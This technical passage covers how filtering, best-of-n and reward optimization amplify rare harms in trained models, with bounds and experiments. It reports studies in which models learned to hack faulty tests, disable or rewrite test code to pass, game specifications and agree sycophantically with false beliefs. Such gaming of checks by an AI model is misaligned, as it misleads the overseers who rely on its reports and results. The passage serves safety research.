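| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

These tests measured reward, not how much more likely any rare action became. A designer can check for such increases by calculating the success rate separately for each situation in the unfiltered data. In the glass example, the success rate after a slip is 1 per cent, so filtering would multiply some action's probability by as much as 100. Training on all the demonstrations of that situation, including the failures, would leave the probability of the grab at its original 1 per cent.

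### Why deterministic settings are safer

If each action always has the same result, the filter can't select for luck. The second factor is 1 for every episode, so a perfect learner reproduces the filtered distribution, and the largest density ratio stays the same. Many standard benchmarks, including simulated walking robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. Paster and colleagues argue that this has hidden the problem.

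Random starting positions can reintroduce the problem, because a filter favours easy starts just as it favours easy tasks. The remedy is again to calculate the ratio separately for each start.

For the numbers to hold, the network's input must also include what has already happened in the episode. Suppose a job includes two safety checks. Demonstrators skip each one 10 per cent of the time, independently, and finish on time only if they skip at least one. That happens in 19 per cent of episodes, so keeping only the on-time episodes makes each of them 5.3 times as likely as before. Both checks are skipped in 5.3 per cent of the kept episodes, up from 1 per cent, and each check is skipped in 53 per cent of them. If the network's input at the second check doesn't show whether the first was skipped, the trained policy will skip each check 53 per cent of the time and both 28 per cent of the time.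 That is about five times the bound, even though only the demonstrators' choices are random in this example.

An environment that is only slightly random doesn't guarantee a small ratio either. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* proves a guarantee for policies conditioned on a target return. If each step departs from its usual result with probability at most d, demonstrators reach the target with probability at least α, and an episode has H steps, then the policy's average return falls short of the target by at most

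d · (1/α + 2) · H²

In the glass example, d is 0.01, α is 0.495 and H is 2, so the shortfall is at most 0.16. The actual shortfall is zero because the policy saves every glass. The guarantee limits the shortfall in return but not the density ratio of the grab.

### Estimating the numbers from a finite dataset

A designer never sees p itself, only N recorded demonstrations and their weights. Let v be the weights rescaled to add up to 1. The three numbers can be estimated as

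KL ≈ log N + Σ v · log v

χ² ≈ N · Σ v² − 1

largest ratio ≈ N · max v

The first estimate is log N minus the entropy of the weights. The same weights appear in importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from weighted samples of another. Its users usually report the effective sample size. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the standard version to the approximation N/(1 + χ²). *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) shows that versions based on the entropy, the squared weights and the largest weight belong to one family and correspond to the Rényi orders 1, 2 and infinity, respectively. Dividing N by any of these effective sample sizes and taking the logarithm gives the estimated divergence of the corresponding order.

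The three can disagree widely. Suppose 999 demonstrations have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100:

| Based on | Effective sample size | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 723 | KL of 0.32 nats |
| Squared weights | 110 | χ² of 8.1 |
| Largest weight | 11 | largest ratio of 91 |

For a filter that keeps exactly 100 of the 1,000, all three effective sample sizes are 100.

With N demonstrations, the estimated KL divergence is at most log N, the estimated chi-squared divergence at most N − 1 and the estimated largest ratio at most N. Elvira and colleagues call it a major defect that the usual effective sample size cannot detect an infinite variance. Exponential weighting of normally distributed scores at 2.30 nats has no largest ratio, but the estimate would typically be about 100 from 1,000 demonstrations and about 3,400 from a million.

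An estimated KL divergence close to log N therefore suggests that the dataset is too small. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) finds that when the chi-squared divergence is infinite but KL is not, accurate estimates need about exp(KL) samples. At 10 nats, that is about 22,000 demonstrations. When the chi-squared divergence is finite, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the required number of samples to 1 + χ².

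A reassuring estimate is weaker evidence, because the demonstrations that would change it may be missing. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) shows that a common check based on the estimated variance will probably pass by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, so the check can pass even when the two distributions are very far apart. The paper argues that any check that itself relies on a weighted estimate is unlikely to be effective.

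*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) demonstrates the blind spot with a target distribution that has five separate peaks. In one test the samples covered all five peaks, and in another they covered only one. The table gives each effective sample size as a fraction of N.

| Based on | Five peaks covered | One peak covered |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Squared weights | 0.79 | 0.73 |
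| Largest weight | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Two of the measures hardly changed when the samples missed four fifths of the target, and the third improved. Mousavi and Elvira propose a measure that also compares the samples' locations and counts how many sources contribute something distinct. The count was about 5 in the first test and 1 in the second. A designer might use this measure on demonstrations to find that 20 people all work in the same way, but couldn't use it to predict what a 21st person would do.

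The weights also have to refer to the original recordings. Some training pipelines resample the data by copying each demonstration in proportion to its weight, then weight every entry equally. The usual effective sample size then equals the number of entries, even if they are all copies of one recording. Someone with only the resampled file would estimate a KL divergence of zero.

### What a clean inspection proves

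Suppose a designer inspects all N demonstrations and finds no harm. If the base rate of harm were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when ε is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95 per cent confidence, then, the base rate is at most 3/N. A top-q filter can multiply it by up to 1/q, so the limit after filtering is

3/(qN)

The designer could instead inspect only the qN demonstrations that the filter keeps. These are samples from π, so finding no harm in them gives a limit of 3/(qN), the same number. With 10,000 demonstrations and q = 0.1, both approaches limit the harm to 0.3 per cent. Inspecting the 9,000 discarded demonstrations doesn't improve the guarantee, because in the worst case all the harm lies among the behaviours that the filter keeps. The two approaches also agree for best-of-n, where N demonstrations yield N/n winners and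 the largest ratio is n.

These limits are far too weak for rare accidents. Showing that a top-10% filter keeps a harm below one in a million would take 30 million harmless demonstrations. Unequal weights weaken the limits further. In the example with one heavily weighted recording, finding no harm in any of the 1,000 demonstrations gives a limit of 91 × 0.3 per cent, or 27 per cent, even if the estimated largest ratio is right.

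The limit also describes the pooled data, and it can be much higher for a single task. If 10,000 demonstrations are split equally between the 90 per cent task and the 1 per cent task, the filter keeps about 4,550 successes, which gives a limit of 0.07 per cent. Only about 50 of those successes come from the 1 per cent task, so the limit for that task is 6 per cent.

Inspecting the data would not reliably catch the violent grab in the glass example. It occurs once in 20,000 demonstrations, so a set of 10,000 has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. In that case the successful episodes include no slips, and the network has to extrapolate when the glass slips. If the set contains a single grab, every slip in the filtered data is followed by a grab.

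### When the network goes beyond its data

Even with unlimited data, training rarely makes a network match the filtered distribution exactly. The cloning loss exceeds its minimum by KL(π‖m), where m is the trained policy. This penalizes m for missing behaviours that are in the data, but hardly penalizes it for adding others. If m copies π most of the time and does something entirely new with probability x, then

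KL(π‖m) = −log(1 − x)

A network within 0.01 nats of the minimum loss could therefore do something absent from the data 1 per cent of the time. For a one-in-a-million harm, that is 1,000 times the limit that the top-10% filter guarantees. Excess loss also adds up over an episode. At 0.001 nats per action, it reaches 0.5 nats after 500 actions, so behaviour absent from the data could appear in 39 per cent of episodes.

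Stricter filtering makes this worse by leaving less data to learn from. In the theory of percentile cloning, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of demonstrations kept. Keeping a tenth of them makes that part 1.8 times larger, before counting the effect of a lower α.

The network can also learn something other than what the filter selected for. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so passing every test required a "hack", code written specially for the faulty case. With an instruction that encouraged hacking, the model produced hacks 28 per cent of the time. The researchers then used best-of-10 sampling, an automated judge and manual checks to keep only honest solutions, and fine-tuned the same model on the 146 that remained.

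The model hacked less than before when the training prompts kept the instruction, but when they omitted it, the model hacked significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. Hacks had a density ratio of zero in the filtered data, so every bound derived from the filter would have put the probability of hacking at zero.

The likely cause is the reasoning written before each answer, which the filter didn't score. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32 per cent included an intention to pass them and 20 per cent contained a remark that one of the tests was wrong. The researchers think that the model learned to think about passing tests and that this led it to hack. A commenter suggested training on the answers alone to check whether the reasoning causes the hacking, and the post's author agreed this would be valuable.

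Part of the result comes from the choice of baseline. The filter's numbers compare the honest solutions with everything the model wrote under the instruction. The researchers compared the trained model with the model before training, run without the instruction, and relative to that baseline the test-focused reasoning was already a large shift. Human demonstrators can create the same mismatch if they work under instructions or incentives that the learner never sees.

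The effect also depended on the starting model. The same 146 examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. Every model hacked more with the instruction removed than with it left in. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't think the mechanism explains why today's leading models hack. More generally, a model can behave worse after training on examples that each pass a safety screen.

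Later training can also amplify something the filter let through. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked a stronger model, o4-mini, to solve about 16,000 arithmetic puzzles by editing a program, and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the program's own tests. About 1.2 per cent of these passed by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests. The filter barely changed the distribution of solutions, with a KL divergence of about 0.03 nats and a largest density ratio of 1.03.

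Models fine-tuned on this data almost never cheated at first. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the tests. Several models that had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone now did so within 100 steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating in 96 per cent of its answers. Raising the cheating rate from 1.2 to 96 per cent takes at least 4.1 nats, so nearly all the optimization came after the filter. But the filtered data seems to have influenced which cheat the model learned. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the tests, whereas a smaller model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number.

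The share of cheats in the data mattered too. In three small models fine-tuned on 2,000 examples each, cheating began later during reinforcement learning when 5 per cent of the examples were cheats than when 10 or 20 per cent were. In two of the three, it also levelled off at a lower rate, which for Qwen2.5-3B was about 19 per cent, compared with roughly 50 per cent at the higher shares. Nobody could have predicted from the filter's numbers which models were vulnerable. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same 15,599 solutions as Qwen2.5-7B and went through the same reinforcement learning, but it hardly ever cheated.

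## What have experiments found as selection gets stronger?

Carey ran the most direct test of a filter on human demonstrations, using three simulated games. In each game, the score leaves out part of what the designer wants, and a reinforcement learner trained on the score exploits that omission.

| Game | Score | What the designer wants | What the reinforcement learner did | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
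| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Hop forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there indefinitely | 380 |

Carey ranked the recordings by score and trained networks to imitate the top 50, 25, 10 or 1 per cent. These filters have KL divergences of 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 4.61 nats. (The settings come from the results. The methods section gives a narrower range, from 50 down to 12.5 per cent.)

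In all three games, the filtered policies achieved more of what the designer wanted than the reinforcement learner did. In Hopper, the top-1% filter was also clearly better than plain imitation of all the recordings, but the milder filters made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the filtered policies did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

The theory gave a guarantee only for Video Pinball, the one game where the unscored part of the reward could never be positive. That guarantee limits the hidden loss but doesn't ensure an improvement on imitation, so the result doesn't contradict it. Hopper probably went better because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so selecting by score favored good recordings.

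Small datasets may explain some of the disappointing results. The top 1 per cent contains 38 recordings in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Stricter filtering in Video Pinball didn't even clearly raise points, which suggests that the networks failed to reproduce the filtered distribution.

The bounds on harm assume that the density ratio is at most 1/q. The policy trained on Hopper, the game with the clearest gain, also broke this assumption. The demonstrators used keys that pushed each joint with a force of −1, 0 or 1, but the trained policy applied the average of the pushes it predicted. It could therefore apply a force of 0.3, which no demonstrator could, so the density ratio of such an action is infinite.

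### Varying the percentile

Most other tests of percentile filters, including the earlier ones on simulated walking robots and robot hands, measure task performance and not harm.

In *Filter, Then Reweight*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied the percentile cutoff when training a small language model on its own attempts at maths problems, with a larger teacher model providing feedback on every token. Before each update, they discarded the attempts with the lowest average log-probability under the teacher, because they expected the teacher's feedback on them to be unreliable. The filter therefore favours attempts that resemble what the teacher would write, whether or not their answers are right.

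| Attempts discarded | KL of the filter, in nats | Average accuracy on eight maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 58.5% |
| 20% | 0.22 | 60.8% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 58.1% |

Discarding 10 per cent did slightly worse than discarding nothing, so the peak at 20 per cent could be partly chance. Discarding 40 per cent hurt most on hard problems, and accuracy on one competition fell from 60.8 to 55.0 per cent. The filter ranks the attempts at all the problems in a batch together, so a strict cut may remove most of the attempts at the hard ones. Training ran for 165 updates, but the KL figures describe only one batch, so they don't measure how far the finished model moved.

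Li and colleagues also tried giving whole attempts gradual weights instead of discarding the worst. Average accuracy was 58.7 per cent, about two points below the filter's. In the robot-hand experiment, the gradual rule was two points better than keeping the top half. Neither result is strong evidence that one type of rule generally works better.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

None of these percentile filters exceeded 5 nats. Experiments on language models can apply stronger selection, because a model can produce thousands of candidates for the same task.

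Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the experimental design for this work in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized answers against a proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

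Writing d for √KL, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, a gain that peaks at 3 nats is gone by 12 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

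Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The curve then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right for very small shifts, because its slope is infinite at zero.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold score fell less under strong selection. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

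Random error alone cannot explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the true gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

share = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, half the apparent gain is real, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the proxy's scores being less reliable on answers unlike those in its training data.

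### Why KL didn't put the methods on one scale

Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to produce the same rise or fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL works well for comparing different settings of one method but shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A policy can change in ways that add KL without affecting the score. A small, well-aimed change can also have a large effect on behaviour while adding little KL.

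The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. This result may be sensitive to the training settings.

OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law also notes that the same KL divergence can bring different gains depending on the optimization method. In WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats, yet it outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning. The post suggests this was partly because the system could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

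The gold model is a neural network trained on human preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure any mismatch between the gold model's scores and what people want. The KL divergences for best-of-n also come from the standard formula, which gives only an upper bound for language models.

### How much selection the scoring data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the scoring model learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. Then

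gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The first quantity in the minimum gives the ceiling σ · √(2KL) derived earlier. The second comes from the data, since M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses to the prompt, so the learner cannot expect to do better than the best of those 2pM.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, the data limit is log 601, or 6.4 nats. Selecting more strongly than that cannot raise the ceiling on the gain above 3.6σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit to 7.1 nats and the ceiling to only 3.8σ. Each extra nat of useful selection takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

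The same reasoning applies to a demonstration filter whose score comes from human preferences. A top-1% filter has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, so the preference comparisons need to cover at least about 100 behaviours relevant to each task. With fewer behaviours, the data limit is below the filter's KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts with up to 300 comparisons each. The rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gain, and it fitted both best-of-n and a method that reweights the original policy. These results support the square-root growth that the 2022 experiments found at small KL divergences, and the rule adds a limit that depends on the data.

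### When wrong answers have the higher scores

On problems with right and wrong answers, best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct candidate beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this by comparing the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. If scores are normally distributed and those of wrong answers vary enough, best-of-n can favour wrong answers as n grows, even if correct answers score higher on average.

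A top-q filter has the same weakness. Suppose half of all attempts are correct, and their scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the scores of incorrect attempts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Fraction kept | KL in nats | Share of kept attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 38% | 0.98 | 66% |
| 12% | 2.08 | 63% |
| 2.3% | 3.78 | 50% |
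| 0.26% | 5.96 | 26% |

The filter helps most at about 1 nat, and beyond 3.8 nats the results are worse than with no filter. The paper derives a test that uses only the scores, without labels for which answers are correct, to estimate the risk of drawing too many candidates. Its experiments confirm that the tails explain when more candidates help and when they lead to reward hacking.

### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

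*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves how much best-of-n can lose to errors in the score. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the score over ordinary samples from p. The average error after selection is the average of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

e · √(1 + χ²) = e · √( n² / (2n − 1) )

For large n, the limit is about e · √(n/2). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and e is 0.1, the limit is 0.23 for n = 10 and 1.0 for n = 200. At 200 candidates, or 4.3 nats, the error could cancel the largest possible reward. The paper shows that on some problems the loss does grow in proportion to √n.

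More candidates also make it more likely that the batch contains a good answer, so there is a best value of n, the number of candidates. Even at that value, the worst-case shortfall from a good policy shrinks only as e^(2/3), where e is the error, while under the best possible method it shrinks in proportion to e. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 leaves a shortfall of 0.01 under best-of-n and 0.001 under the best method.

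The paper's remedy samples from the distribution with linear weights, which is optimal under a chi-squared penalty. It draws a batch of candidates to work out the weights, then accepts each candidate with probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one accepted. The penalty sets the strength of selection, so unlike in best-of-n, drawing more candidates makes the sampling more accurate without strengthening the selection.

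In experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, best-of-n's accuracy on grade-school maths rose and then fell as n grew, while its proxy score kept rising. True reward can therefore fall even when it is measured by correct answers instead of a gold model's score. With 8,192 candidates, or about 8 nats, and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n's accuracy was 5.6 per cent below that of ordinary samples, while the chi-squared method's was 0.9 per cent above. With stronger reward models the two methods performed similarly, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison favoured the chi-squared method, because the researchers tuned its penalty but kept n at 8,192.

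They expected small differences on tests like these. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal policy is a pass/fail filter, and every behaviour that passes has the same density ratio. Their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal in this case.

Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, soften best-of-n to protect the private preference data behind a reward model, which someone could learn about by seeing which answers the system selects. They add random noise to every score before picking the highest. With Gumbel noise, this is mathematically the same as soft best-of-n, and the scale of the noise is the temperature β.

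The noise also limits the gap between proxy and true reward. If the errors in the reward are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average overestimate approaches s²/β as n grows, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it grows without limit. With s = 0.35 and β = 0.5, s²/β is about 0.25.

Jain and colleagues tested 12 combinations of reward model and test with 4,096 candidates, or about 7.3 nats. Ordinary best-of-n reduced accuracy in four of them. The softened version, which protects against bad scores, reduced it in none. But the softened version did worse than ordinary best-of-n in seven, mostly where the reward model was good, because softening loses some of the value of a good score.

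Both studies used the same language model, the same four reward models and similar tests, but their results for ordinary best-of-n differ. The figures below are percentage changes in accuracy from the original model.

| Test and reward model | *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, n = 8,192 | Jain and colleagues, n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, OASST | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Grade-school maths, Gemma | +4.1 | −1.9 |
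| Maths and chemistry exams, OASST | −5.6 | +2.5 |
| Maths and chemistry exams, Llama | +25.4 | −12.7 |
| Competition maths, OASST | +3.3 | −5.2 |

Some of these figures have wide margins of error, but the 38-point gap for the Llama reward model is far too large to be due to chance. Doubling n adds only 0.69 nats, so the number of candidates is an unlikely explanation. The drop with OASST on grade-school maths is the more dependable result because it appears in both studies. A designer can't assume that a reward model that works at 8 nats in one set-up will also work at 8 nats in another.

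### Measuring the bad behaviour itself

Average accuracy or reward doesn't show how often a particular bad behaviour occurs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. They derive the same covariance identity for best-of-n that was used earlier for the probability of harm, so sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers have a higher average density ratio than other answers. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and which of the two scored higher predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

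Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction can reverse as selection gets stronger. Suppose 10 per cent of behaviours are bad. Good behaviours all score 1, while 99 per cent of bad ones score 0 and the other 1 per cent score 10. Exponential weighting then has these effects:

| β | KL in nats | Share of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 14% |
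| 1 | 5.9 | 90% |

A designer who tested only β = 5 would conclude that the filter reduces bad behaviour.

Reinforcement learning can also increase bad behaviour that is already fairly common. One example is specification gaming, where a model scores well by doing something the designer doesn't want. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open models and found that training for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 per cent.

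Best-of-n experiments can miss rare behaviours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether best-of-n finds an exploit depends on the exploit's original probability and the number of draws. If an exploit has the highest score and a probability of one in a million, best-of-60,000 returns it only 6 per cent of the time, which would hardly change the average gold score.

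No published experiment appears to have measured how much a demonstration filter amplifies a rare harm and compared the result with the predicted bound. Carey's Video Pinball test comes close. It reports the hidden loss from trapping the ball but doesn't compare that loss with the k/q limit, and its 380 recordings would probably contain no examples of a behaviour rarer than about one in 550. The earlier study of models that cheat on number puzzles counted a rare harm in its filtered data, but its filter was too weak to amplify the harm noticeably.

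The experiment would be practical in a simulator with trained programs as demonstrators. If they caused a planted harm once in 1,000 episodes, 100,000 recordings would contain about 100 examples. Keeping the top 10% of recordings could raise the rate to at most 1%, so a policy that matched the filtered data would cause at most about 100 harms in 10,000 episodes. A count far above that would show that training had raised the harm rate above the bound.
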